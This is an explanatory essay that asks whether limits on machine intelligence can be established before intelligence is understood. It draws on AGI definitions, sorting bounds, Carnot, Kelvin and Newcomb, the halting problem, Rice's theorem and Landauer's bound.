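# Can limits on machine intelligence be established before intelligence is understood?

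## What a limit on machine intelligence is, and what is not understood

A limit on machine intelligence is a bound on what artificial systems can achieve, not a rule about what people may build. Philosophers, mathematicians and engineers have argued over such limits since the first electronic computers. Some hold that machines will never acquire certain human abilities, and others that nothing prevents them from doing so. There is no agreed account of what intelligence is, so it is an open question which limits anyone can yet know.

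Two publications from 2026 disagree sharply about whether machines can match or exceed human intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, hold that "no machine will ever achieve" artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a machine that matches the general intelligence of human beings. They consider it mathematically impossible because nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a system as complex as a person. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, think it unlikely that AI would level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts large collectives of AI systems. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, was blunter, telling the Financial Times, "We don't see anything slowing down," as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is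 no end to the rainbow" for AI scaling*.

The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Genewein and colleagues grant that physical law and the theory of computation would limit even a superintelligence. Landgrebe and Smith grant that present systems write mostly correct sentences and are very effective in software engineering if people review the output carefully. Amodei's remark describes the trend so far, which is compatible with a limit later on.

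### The form of a limit

A limit on machine intelligence is a statement that no system in a particular class, given particular resources, can exceed a particular level of performance on a particular task. "Machines can never be creative" cannot be proved or refuted until someone specifies the class, the resources, the task and the level.

Sorting provides a small, precise example. Five cards lie face down, each with a different number. A player has to put them in order. She may point to any two cards, and a helper tells her which has the larger number. How many comparisons must she be ready to make?

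Five cards can lie in 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 different orders. Each comparison has two possible answers, so six comparisons can produce at most 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 different sequences of answers. The player's verdict depends only on these answers, so after six comparisons she has at most 64 possible verdicts for 120 orders. At least two orders must therefore lead to the same verdict, which is wrong for at least one of them. Seven comparisons allow 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 sequences, which is enough by this count, and there is a method that never needs more than seven. The player compares two pairs, then the larger cards of the two pairs, and now has three cards in a known order. She places the fifth card among these three with two more comparisons, starting with the middle card, and then places the remaining card with another two.

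The bound is a worst-case result. A player who compares neighbouring cards from left to right and finds each larger than the last needs only four comparisons. Such luck makes little difference to the average here. If all 120 orders are equally likely, every correct method needs an average of at least log<sub>2</sub> 120, or about 6.9, comparisons. For many other problems, the typical case differs greatly from the worst case.

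The proof does not depend on how the player chooses her comparisons, so the count is the same whether she is a genius, a child with a rule book or a machine that nobody has built yet. It therefore needs no theory of intelligence and covers future systems as well as present ones. But it applies only to methods that sort by comparing pairs. Suppose the cards are numbered from 00 to 99 and a clerk may turn them over. He drops each card into one of ten trays according to its last digit, gathers the cards in the order of the trays, and does the same again with the first digit. This sorts the pile by reading digits, without comparing any two cards, so it does not contradict the theorem.

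The other three terms matter as much. If the task is only to find the largest card, four comparisons are always enough. If the player may sometimes be wrong, six comparisons could give her the right order in up to 64 of the 120 cases. In many arguments about the limits of machines, the theorem is sound and the dispute is over whether a real machine, which may guess, look things up or ask a person, belongs to the class that the theorem describes.

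The sorting bound is a principled limit, meaning that it follows from stated premises for every system in the class. A measured limit is inferred from test results or from a trend. The two kinds of limit support very different conclusions, and Landgrebe and Smith say so even where it weakens their own case. They review the failings of several well-known tests of AI, but note that flawed tests are no evidence that the ability is missing. Their own thesis concerns all possible machines, so no number of test results could establish it.

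### Machines, resources and learning

Several terms from computer science fill in the four places. An algorithm is a procedure of definite steps that someone can follow without insight, such as long multiplication. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing gave this idea an exact form by describing an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine. It reads and writes symbols, one at a time, on a tape of unlimited length, and a finite table of rules determines every step. This simple device can carry out every algorithm anyone has devised. The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by a mechanical procedure.

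A problem is computable if some algorithm solves it given unlimited time and memory, even if the algorithm would take longer than a human lifetime. Computer scientists therefore ask how the number of steps grows with the size *n* of the problem. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps never exceeds a constant times some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*<sup>3</sup>. For *n* = 100, a computer that performs a billion steps a second would finish *n*<sup>3</sup> steps in a millisecond, but would need about 40 trillion years for 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps.

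For problems in the large family known as NP, a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, but finding one may take much longer. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm for such problems exists, but nobody has proved it. The belief also concerns only the worst case, and programs have found provably shortest round trips through tens of thousands of points.

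Most current AI systems do not run on rules that a programmer wrote out. They come from learning from data: an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a program, its parameters, until the program makes few errors on a set of examples. For *n* examples, each an input *x<sub>i</sub>* with its right answer *y<sub>i</sub>*, the learning algorithm looks for a program *f* that makes the average error

(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*), *y<sub>i</sub>*)

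small, where ℓ is a penalty for each wrong answer. The developers, of course, care about inputs outside the set. The standard guarantees that a small error on the examples carries over to new inputs rest on the assumption that both come from the same source, in the same proportions.

A language model is a program of this sort whose basic training task is to predict the next fragment of a text. It produces whole answers by repeating this prediction. Developers usually train it further, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, and many now connect it to tools for running code or searching the web.

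Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench, which Landgrebe and Smith discuss, consists of 2,294 problems from real software projects, and a model solves one if its repair passes the project's own tests. A benchmark score measures performance on its tasks, and is evidence of a wider ability only if the tasks represent that ability fairly and the answers were not in the training data.

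### Definition, measure and theory

"Nobody understands intelligence" can mean that intelligence has no definition, no measure or no theory. A definition would fix what the word applies to, and a measure would assign scores. A theory would explain what produces intelligent behaviour, so that one could predict what a given design will be able to do. A field can have any of these without the others, but people who argue about limits often shift from one meaning to another.

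In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and reported that there was "still no standard definition". The psychologist Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, and Edwin Boring defined it as whatever intelligence tests measure. Among the AI researchers, Marvin Minsky defined it as the ability to solve hard problems, Roger Schank as getting better over time, and Pei Wang as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources.

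These differences matter when the subject is limits. A program that solves hard problems but never improves is intelligent by Minsky's definition but not by Schank's. A machine with unlimited time and memory would not count as intelligent by Wang's definition, so we could learn nothing about intelligence in his sense from a theorem about such a machine.

Legg and Hutter were more hopeful than their list might suggest. They thought many of the definitions meant the same thing, and drew from them a short definition of their own, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turned this into a mathematical measure. They also admitted in that article that "nobody really knows what intelligence is", which *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes.

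"AGI" is no better defined. Legg suggested the term for the title of a 2007 book, and he later told MIT Technology Review's *Google DeepMind wants to define what counts as artificial general intelligence* (2023) that he had no especially clear definition in mind and was thinking more of a field of study than of something to build. The vagueness matters now that companies announce AGI as their goal. Genewein and colleagues mean a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the standard at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult." *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that definition on the ground that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. The same paper also rejects a definition that requires both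 broad generality and performance at or above human level, because no system with finite resources could meet it. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, has declared that AGI has already been achieved. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he had in mind an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

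If Huang is right about what agents can do, the claim "machines will never reach AGI" is already false in his sense of AGI. Under the definition that *AI Must Embrace Specialization* calls unattainable, the claim is true of every finite machine if the objection is sound, but it would not show whether machines can match people.

A definition also does not settle how to measure intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues split their standard into ten abilities, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and several kinds of memory, and test each with tasks adapted from psychologists' tests for people. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points to the total score. OpenAI's language model GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%. Its 2025 successor, GPT-5, scored 57%, with all 10 points for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories.

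*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) takes over the definition and disputes the adding up, since a sum lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. The proposal is to use a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*,

AGI<sub>*p*</sub> = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>10</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) / 10)<sup>1/*p*</sup>,

where each *s* is the score on one ability as a fraction of full marks. At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. Smaller values of *p* penalise an uneven profile more heavily. On GPT-5's published scores, *p* = 1 gives 57% and *p* = 1/2 gives about 49%. As *p* approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, and the single zero for memory storage brings the whole score to 0. The system and the definition are the same throughout.

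*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out another gap in the standard, which is that Hendrycks and colleagues do not specify whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted. A person who does a task only when told to would get the same marks as one who sees that it needs doing.

Psychologists have studied such questions for longer, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes with some surprise that the AGI debate has made little use of their literature, which does contain a definition of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception. They take their ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which is based on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that groups together the tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory describes how abilities cluster in human beings. It is not a theory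 in the sense at issue, because nobody can derive from it whether a neural network of a given size, trained on given data, will have those abilities.

The people who build AI systems openly disagree about what produces intelligence. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes researchers who have left leading companies because they doubt that larger language models will be enough. Some blame the structure of the models, and others blame the way developers train them. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, has said that scaling language models will not lead to human-level AI. The article acknowledges that there is little hard evidence that progress will soon stop, and calls the doubt a hunch. The hunch may well be right. A theory of intelligence would let LeCun derive his conclusion, or let his opponents show where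 it fails, but at present neither can do so.

### Performance and understanding

One way around the missing definition is older than the field. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Turing judged the question "Can machines think?" too unclear to discuss and replaced it with a question about a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's questions in writing. The man tries to mislead the interrogator about which of them is which, while the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

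Turing's replacement question has the four parts of a limit. He restricted the class to digital computers, and asked about imaginable ones with enough storage and speed rather than those of 1950. He also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Asserting a limit here means denying a statement of that kind for every machine in the class. Turing saw that the test works in only one direction, because a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still lose the game by doing it so differently from a person.

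Turing was dismissive of lists of things that machines would never do, such as have a sense of humour or enjoy strawberries and cream. He noted that "no support is usually offered for these statements". He suspected that people were generalising from the machines they had seen, each built for one narrow purpose, and so mistook the limits of those machines for limits on all possible machines.

One objection to a test of behaviour is that behaviour is not what matters. The philosopher John Searle made this objection in 1980 with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out other characters as the book directs, and passes back answers that a native speaker could have written, without understanding the questions or the answers. Since the man does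 everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. The best-known reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system, including the book and the notes, does understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and so become the whole system, but he would still not know any Chinese.

Ned Block described a simpler machine in 1981. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that can take place in, say, an hour. Each time the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would pass the test without doing anything that anyone would call thinking. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system arrives at its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

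Both thought experiments assume that the machine performs well. The room's answers are perfect, and Block's machine converses as well as anyone, so neither argument limits what a machine can do. A reader convinced by Searle may still expect machines to outdo people at every task, and deny only that they understand what they are doing. The same applies to consciousness, or whether there is anything it is like to be such a machine. These are serious questions about minds, but answering them would not settle what level of performance machines can reach.

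Block's machine has another kind of limit, which is that its table would be too large to build. If the interrogator has a thousand sensible things to type at each of thirty turns, the table needs 10<sup>90</sup> entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Any real machine that holds such a conversation must use far less storage, so it has to work out most of its answers when the questions come.

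Landgrebe and Smith's thesis is about performance in this sense. They claim that no computer program can reproduce the behaviour of a human being in an open-ended environment. They describe their position as a version of strict materialism and expressly reject the idea that intelligence involves something non-physical.

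## Whether a limit can be known before its subject is understood

Landgrebe and Smith claim to know a limit on every possible machine at a time when nobody has a theory of intelligence. A short argument leads to the conclusion that nobody can be in that position:

1. To put a bound on what something can do, one must know what determines what it does.
2. Nobody knows what determines intelligence.
3. Therefore nobody is now justified in asserting any bound on machine intelligence.

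This is the argument from ignorance. Logic textbooks use the same name for the fallacy of taking a claim to be false because nobody has proved it. The argument above does not commit this fallacy, since its conclusion concerns only what people are entitled to assert. Concluding that machine intelligence has no limit would commit it, because a limit can exist before anyone suspects it, as the maximum efficiency of heat engines did.

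Without a theory of intelligence, premise 2 is hard to deny. Premise 1 is a claim about knowledge in general, so we can test it against the history of science. One sound bound on something not yet understood would refute it. The bound on sorting cards already casts some doubt on premise 1, because the proof doesn't depend on how the player thinks. Heat is a better test because, unlike sorting, it was once a mystery.

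### Carnot and the steam engine

By 1824 steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for over a century, and people often asked whether engineers could go on improving them indefinitely. Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, took up the question in a short book that year. He wrote of the engines that "their theory is very little understood" and that attempts to improve them still proceeded almost by chance. An excellent engine of the time raised about 104 tonnes by one metre for each kilogram of coal it burned, or about 3% of the energy in the coal, and nobody could have inferred the limit from performance like that.

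Carnot's theory of heat was wrong. He took heat to be a fluid, caloric, that nobody can create or destroy. He thought caloric drove an engine by flowing from the hot furnace to the cold condenser, much as water drives a mill by falling, and that all of it reached the condenser. In fact heat is a form of energy, and an engine turns part of it into work, so less heat reaches the condenser than left the furnace. Carnot himself wrote in a footnote that the theory's main principles needed careful examination.

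Carnot's argument starts from the premise that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, one that produces work without using anything up. According to Erlichson (1999), Carnot found this premise in his father's work on mechanics and extended it to heat.

An ideal engine runs between a hot body and a cold body, both so large that they keep their temperatures. It has no friction, and in it heat never passes directly from something hot to something appreciably colder. Such an engine can run backwards, so the work it produces by carrying some heat from the hot body to the cold one is enough to make it carry the same heat back. If an inventor had a better engine, which got more work out of the same heat, part of that work could drive the ideal engine in reverse. The ideal engine would return all the heat to the hot body, so both bodies would be as they were, and some work would remain. The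 pair could repeat this forever and produce unlimited work from nothing. Since that is impossible, the better engine cannot exist.

Carnot concluded that "the motive power of heat is independent of the agents employed to realize it". Only the two temperatures matter, whether the engine uses steam, air, alcohol vapour or a metal bar that swells and shrinks. The argument assumes nothing about how the inventor's engine works inside, so it also applies to steam turbines and nuclear power stations, which nobody had yet imagined.

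The discovery that heat is not a fluid damaged the proof, and the German physicist Rudolf Clausius and his British colleague William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, repaired it around 1850. In modern terms, the efficiency of an engine is the share of the heat from the hot body that it turns into work, and it cannot exceed

1 − *T*<sub>c</sub>/*T*<sub>h</sub>,

where *T*<sub>c</sub> and *T*<sub>h</sub> are the temperatures of the cold and hot bodies, measured from absolute zero in kelvins. For a hot body at 500 K and a cold one at 300 K, the limit is 1 − 300/500, or 40%. Out of every 1,000 joules of heat, an engine can turn at most 400 into work, and at least 600 must go to the cold body.

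Suppose someone claims to get 450 joules of work from 1,000 joules of heat and to pass only 550 to the cold body. She could use 400 of the 450 joules to run an ideal engine backwards, which would take 600 joules from the cold body and deliver 1,000 to the hot one. The hot body would be unchanged, the cold body would have lost 50 joules, and 50 joules of work would remain. This creates no energy, so the ban on perpetual motion in the ordinary sense does not exclude it. But such a pair of engines could drive a ship on the heat of the sea alone. Kelvin made it a separate principle that no machine working in a repeating cycle can do that, and this principle is one form of the second law of thermodynamics.

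The need to repair Carnot's proof gives premise 1 some support. The proof used a false theory at one step, so perhaps nobody knew the limit until physicists had corrected that theory. The sound proof does require that heat and work are both forms of energy, but it doesn't require any account of what heat consists of. James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann later worked out in detail how heat arises from the motion of molecules, and their work did not change the limit.

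Carnot also could not calculate the maximum that the formula gives, though he could show that it existed and depended only on the temperatures. He did not know, for example, whether a given amount of heat produces more work in falling from 100 to 50 degrees or from 50 to zero. He did have an exact measure of an engine's output, the weight it lifts multiplied by the height, and a definite class of machines, since he expressly set aside those driven by men, animals, wind or falling water. A fuel cell, which makes electricity from fuel without burning it, is not a heat engine and may exceed the formula without contradicting it.

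Premise 1 is false as stated, because one can establish limits on what a thing does without knowing how it does it. But in other cases people, including Kelvin, have tried this and failed badly.

### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

Kelvin (1862), in *On the secular cooling of the earth*, set out to limit the time available to geologists, many of whom assumed that the Earth had no assignable age. Miners knew that rock gets warmer with depth, by roughly 1°F for every 50 feet. Heat must therefore be escaping from the interior. Kelvin supposed that the Earth had once been molten, had solidified at a uniform high temperature, and had then cooled from the surface inwards as a solid body, like a roast in a freezer. The cooled outer layer thickens with time, and the rise in temperature per foot gets gentler. If *T* is the difference between the starting temperature and that of the surface, *G* is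 the present rise in temperature per foot, and κ is a number for how readily temperature differences even out in rock, the time since the Earth solidified is

*t* = *T*<sup>2</sup> / (π κ *G*<sup>2</sup>).

With *T* at 7,000°F and κ at about 400 square feet a year, this gives 98 million years. At 10,000°F, which Kelvin thought an extremely high estimate of the temperature of melting rock, it gives 200 million. He allowed for his ignorance of how rock behaves at great heat and concluded that the Earth had probably solidified between 20 million and 400 million years ago. Geologists now put its age at about 4.5 billion years, more than ten times his upper limit.

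Kelvin had stated his conditions with some care. He considered whether something inside the Earth might be generating heat, and thought the source "could scarcely be other than chemical affinity". He judged slow underground combustion extremely improbable, though not absolutely impossible, and preferred to treat the Earth as an inert body "in the present state of science". In an article on the Sun from the same year, he found it almost certain that the Sun had lit the Earth for less than 500 million years. Oddly, he attached a condition only to his claim about the future, that the Sun could not light the Earth for many million years more "unless sources now unknown to us are prepared in the great storehouse of creation".

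The Sun's unknown source of heat turned out to be nuclear fusion, the joining of hydrogen into helium. The geophysicists Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter argue in American Scientist (2007) that an unknown heat source does not explain Kelvin's error about the Earth's age, although many people attribute it to his not knowing about radioactivity. Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found in 1903 that radioactive decay releases heat, and the Earth contains radioactive elements. But adding this heat to Kelvin's calculation does not overturn his conclusion, because conduction through rock is so slow that heat from deep in a rigid Earth would not yet have reached the surface. Bad measurements do not explain the error either, since the same calculation with today's best values still gives between 24 and 96 million years.

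Kelvin mistakenly assumed that the Earth's interior is rigid. John Perry, an engineer who had once been his assistant, pointed this out in 1895 after failing to persuade him in private. If the interior can flow, hot material keeps rising to the underside of a thin solid lid, and the temperature near the surface can keep rising steeply with depth for far longer. According to the calculation in American Scientist, a lid 50 kilometres thick over a perfectly mixed interior would fit the measurements for any age up to 2 or 3 billion years.

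Kelvin thought the Earth was solid because he had argued that the planet as a whole was more rigid than a globe of glass, and probably more rigid than steel. The Earth's mantle, the thick layer of rock under the crust, does resist forces that last hours or days, but it flows under forces that last millions of years. Kelvin wrongly applied a conclusion about short time scales to much longer ones.

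Perry had suggested several ways in which heat might move more easily at depth, including that hot rock conducts better than cold. His *On the Age of the Earth* (1895) gave the mathematics of a cooling sphere whose conductivity varies with its temperature. Kelvin turned to laboratory evidence and replied that there was no ground for assuming greater conductivity at higher temperatures, a reply printed in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*. This answered one of Perry's suggestions but did not address convection, the flow of hot material. Meanwhile, *On the Age of the World* (1895) reported that Kelvin had lowered his own estimate to about 24 million years. In 1899 the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin quoted him as putting the date between 20 and 40 million years ago, "probably much nearer twenty than forty". The width of Kelvin's range had shrunk from 380 million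 years to 20 million, while the true age was more than a hundred times the new upper limit. Better data on rocks made the estimate more precise but could not show that the model had left out a way for heat to move.

Radioactivity did eventually settle the question of the Earth's age, because the steady decay of certain elements allows geologists to date rocks directly. The conservation of energy, the one general principle in Kelvin's calculation, still held.

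### Newcomb and the flying machine

The eminent American astronomer Simon Newcomb limited his case against flying machines to the materials and forces then known, although people often quote him as having proved that aeroplanes were impossible. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), he argued that a machine able to carry even one man would require "some new metal or some new force". In a second article, published in October 1903 (according to Today in Science History) and reprinted in his *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, he denied that any "combination of known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" could carry people long distances through the air. He considered this demonstrated as completely as any physical fact could be. But he also wrote that only a bold prophet would set a limit to possible discoveries, and he allowed that the twentieth century might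 find forces that would carry people faster than any bird.

Eight weeks later, on 17 December 1903, Orville and Wilbur Wright flew a machine of wood, cloth and wire with a petrol engine. They had discovered no new metal or force, so the careful version of Newcomb's claim was also false. For a while he could have defended it by pointing to the words "long distances", because the longest flight that day covered 852 feet, but in 1905 the brothers flew 24 miles. When Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* printed Newcomb's sentence about known substances next to the news.

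Newcomb's argument rested mainly on geometry. If a builder doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight grows eightfold and the area of its wings only fourfold, so each square foot of wing must carry twice as much. He expected the first successful flyer to be the work of a watchmaker and to carry nothing heavier than an insect.

The geometry is correct, but it compares machines of the same shape flying at the same speed. Newcomb acknowledged the first restriction after Alexander Graham Bell objected that a builder could change the design. A wing's lift also grows with the square of its speed, so the doubled machine need only fly about 1.4 times as fast. Newcomb knew that enough speed could hold up any weight, and he estimated that a surface ten feet square would bear a man at a few hundred feet a second. He set this aside because he could not see how anyone would slow down and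 land. He considered steam and electricity as power sources but not the petrol engine, which already powered cars. Some failed predictions about AI likewise drew a conclusion about all designs from a sound result about one.

He was right to reject the inference "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible". He reminded his readers that mathematicians had tried for thousands of years to construct a square equal in area to a given circle before they proved that it could not be done. He suggested that flight might be a similar problem, but he had only this comparison and no proof. The proof about the circle applies to every construction with ruler and compass, including those that nobody has tried.

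### What a limit requires

Carnot ruled out producing work without consuming anything, however an engine might attempt it. Kelvin listed the ways he knew a planet might stay warm, Newcomb listed the ways he knew a machine might stay in the air, and both treated their lists as complete. Only the Sun contained a mechanism that no physicist of the time could have listed, while convection and petrol engines were both familiar. The word "known" in a claim like Newcomb's is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears, because it is very hard to survey everything people could do with what they already know.

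A premise that covers every mechanism may be false. Carnot assumed that perpetual motion was impossible because mechanics forbade it in purely mechanical devices, every attempt at it had failed, and heat and electricity were presumably motions of some kind and so subject to the same laws. Some people thought the electric battery was an exception until they noticed that batteries run down. Carnot was extending a rule from cases he understood to cases he did not, as Kelvin did with the rigidity of rock.

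The ban on perpetual motion stands out because of how much it has survived since it was adopted. Newcomb himself wrote that radium, which gives off heat without any visible fuel, seemed almost to "embody perpetual motion itself". The heat turned out to come from a finite store of energy in radium's atoms. The principle therefore held for a phenomenon that nobody had in mind when they adopted it, which is much better evidence for a limit than a long run of failures in one line of work.

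A weaker version of Premise 1 fits these cases: to bound what something can do, one must know a constraint that holds for everything that could be producing it, but need not know what is actually producing it. With this premise, the argument from ignorance supports only the narrower conclusion that nobody can now justify a bound on machine intelligence that depends on how intelligence arises. Bounds that hold however it arises are still possible. They have to concern performance on a stated task, because intelligence has no agreed measure comparable to Carnot's lifted weight.

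Several premises could set limits on machine intelligence before intelligence is understood, as the impossibility of perpetual motion set a limit on heat engines before heat was understood. One is that a machine only carries out algorithms. From this, Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Others come from physics. A computer needs energy, and no signal within or between computers travels faster than light.

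Another concerns information. Suppose that a coin lands heads 70% of the time and that nothing a guesser can observe has any bearing on the next toss. If she calls heads with probability *q*, she is right with probability

0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*,

which is never more than 0.7. The calculation applies to any guesser, however intelligent, because it does not mention how she arrives at her call. It fails only if she gets hold of something relevant, say by filming the thumb that flicks the coin, and in that case the premise about what she can observe was false.

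Because these premises cover every mechanism, they all hold for people as well as for machines, so none of them alone can show that machines must remain below human level. Showing that would require a premise that is true of machines but not of brains.

Newcomb faced the same difficulty with birds, which show that flight is possible. He argued that a bird weighs less than a man and has muscles and nerves, which no engine could match. These differences were real, but none was necessary for flight. Someone who points to a feature that brains have and computers lack must likewise show that nothing else could serve the same function, and it is hard to see how to show this without a theory of what the feature contributes to intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith rely instead on their premise that nobody can model the human mind adequately. That premise can establish a limit, as Carnot's did, only if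 building a machine with human abilities requires such a model.

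## Limits on every computer

If machines can only carry out algorithms, then no machine can solve the halting problem, which is to say correctly, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. A solution would help repair software that freezes, and it would also settle some open questions in mathematics. For example, nobody knows whether there is an odd perfect number, meaning an odd number that equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as the even number 6 equals 1 + 2 + 3. A short program can test the odd numbers in order and stop at the first perfect one, so knowing whether that program stops would answer the question.

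### The diagonal argument

Suppose that somebody has written a checker, *H*, that solves the halting problem. Given any program *p* and any input *x*, *H* answers either "stops" or "runs for ever", and it is always right. This leads to a contradiction in four steps:

1. A program is a piece of text, so a program can receive the text of any program as its input, including its own.
2. Anyone who has *H* can use it to write a new program, *Q*. When *Q* receives the text of a program *p*, it runs *H* to find out whether *p* stops when given its own text.
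3. If *H* answers "stops", *Q* enters an endless loop. If *H* answers "runs for ever", *Q* stops at once.
4. Now give *Q* its own text. If *H* answers that *Q* will stop, *Q* runs for ever. If *H* answers that *Q* will run for ever, *Q* stops. *H* is wrong in both cases.

So there is no such checker. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because it can be pictured as a table, with a row for every program and a column for every program's text. Each entry records whether the row's program stops on the column's text. *Q* does the opposite of every entry on the diagonal, so it differs from each program in the table in at least one column. But if *H* existed, *Q* would be a program with its own row in the table.

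The proof does not depend on how *H* reaches its answers, so it applies to a neural network as much as to hand-written rules, and more memory or speed would not help.

Textbooks usually credit the proof that the halting problem is undecidable to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the word "halt" does not occur in that paper, and that Turing designed his machines to run forever. He proved that no algorithm can determine whether a given program will ever print a given symbol, a problem equivalent to the halting problem. Stephen Kleene published the familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

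In the early 1950s, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from stopping to almost everything else a program might do. His theorem concerns properties of a program's behaviour, such as returning the square of every number it receives, not properties of its text, such as having fewer than a hundred lines. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property.

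No program can perfectly test whether other programs square numbers. Suppose someone had such a test and wanted to know whether a program *a* stops on an input *i*. They could write a program *t* that takes a number *n*, runs *a* on *i*, and then returns *n*<sup>2</sup>. If *a* stops on *i*, *t* squares numbers. If *a* runs for ever, *t* never returns anything. Applying the test to *t* would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same construction works for other properties of a program's behaviour.

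Rice's theorem is about an infinite family of questions, one for each program, so it does not imply that any particular program is beyond analysis. Programmers can write code in a restricted form that makes it easy to prove correct. A checker can also return "unknown" when it fails. *Solving the Unsolvable* (2011), an editorial in a computing journal, describes its author's surprise at an article by Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko arguing that "proving termination is not always impossible". Tools of the kind they described sometimes give no answer but never give a wrong one. These tools have proved that moderately large pieces of real software, such as Windows device drivers, always finish.

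The halting theorem does not strictly apply to a real computer, because its memory is finite. A machine with 300 bits of memory and no further input has 2<sup>300</sup> possible states. If it runs for more steps than that, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same cycle forever. A checker with a larger memory could therefore find out whether the machine halts by waiting that many steps, but 2<sup>300</sup> is about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, which is far too many to wait for. A practical checker has to use some feature of the particular program.

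Some writers on AI safety apply these theorems to whether an AI system is aligned, meaning that it behaves as people intend. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) takes any proposed verifier and constructs a model that the verifier misjudges, much as *H* misjudges *Q*. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can evaluate the alignment of an AGI able to run any program. Both arguments rule out a verifier that handles every conceivable model, but they do not rule out building one capable system together with a proof that it has some particular safety property. Even for a single system, the question can be undecidable if the system will run any program it receives, because there are then infinitely many inputs to ask about.

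### Energy and speed

Physics limits computers in a different way. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found the least heat that a computer must give off when it erases one bit, a single 0 or 1. It is

*k*<sub>B</sub>*T* ln 2,

where *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules.

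One way to derive the bound uses Kelvin's principle that no machine working in a cycle can run on the heat of the sea alone. In 1929 Leo Szilard imagined a box containing a single molecule of gas. A device slides a partition into the middle, records which half the molecule is in, and lets the molecule push the partition into the empty half. As its space doubles, the molecule does *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* ln 2 of work and takes the same amount of heat from its surroundings. The box is then as it was at the start, but the device still holds a record of one bit, which it must erase before the next cycle. If erasing the bit took less than *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* ln 2 of work, the device could go on producing work from the surrounding heat alone, which Kelvin's principle forbids. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) credits Charles Bennett with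 showing in 1982 that the device can in principle make the record without doing any of this work, so all of it must go into the erasure.

Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, tested Landauer's bound with a microscopic particle in a trap that had two low points, which stood for 0 and 1. The more slowly they erased the bit, the closer the average heat came to the bound. Chattopadhyay and colleagues put the energy use of today's computers at about a billion times the bound.

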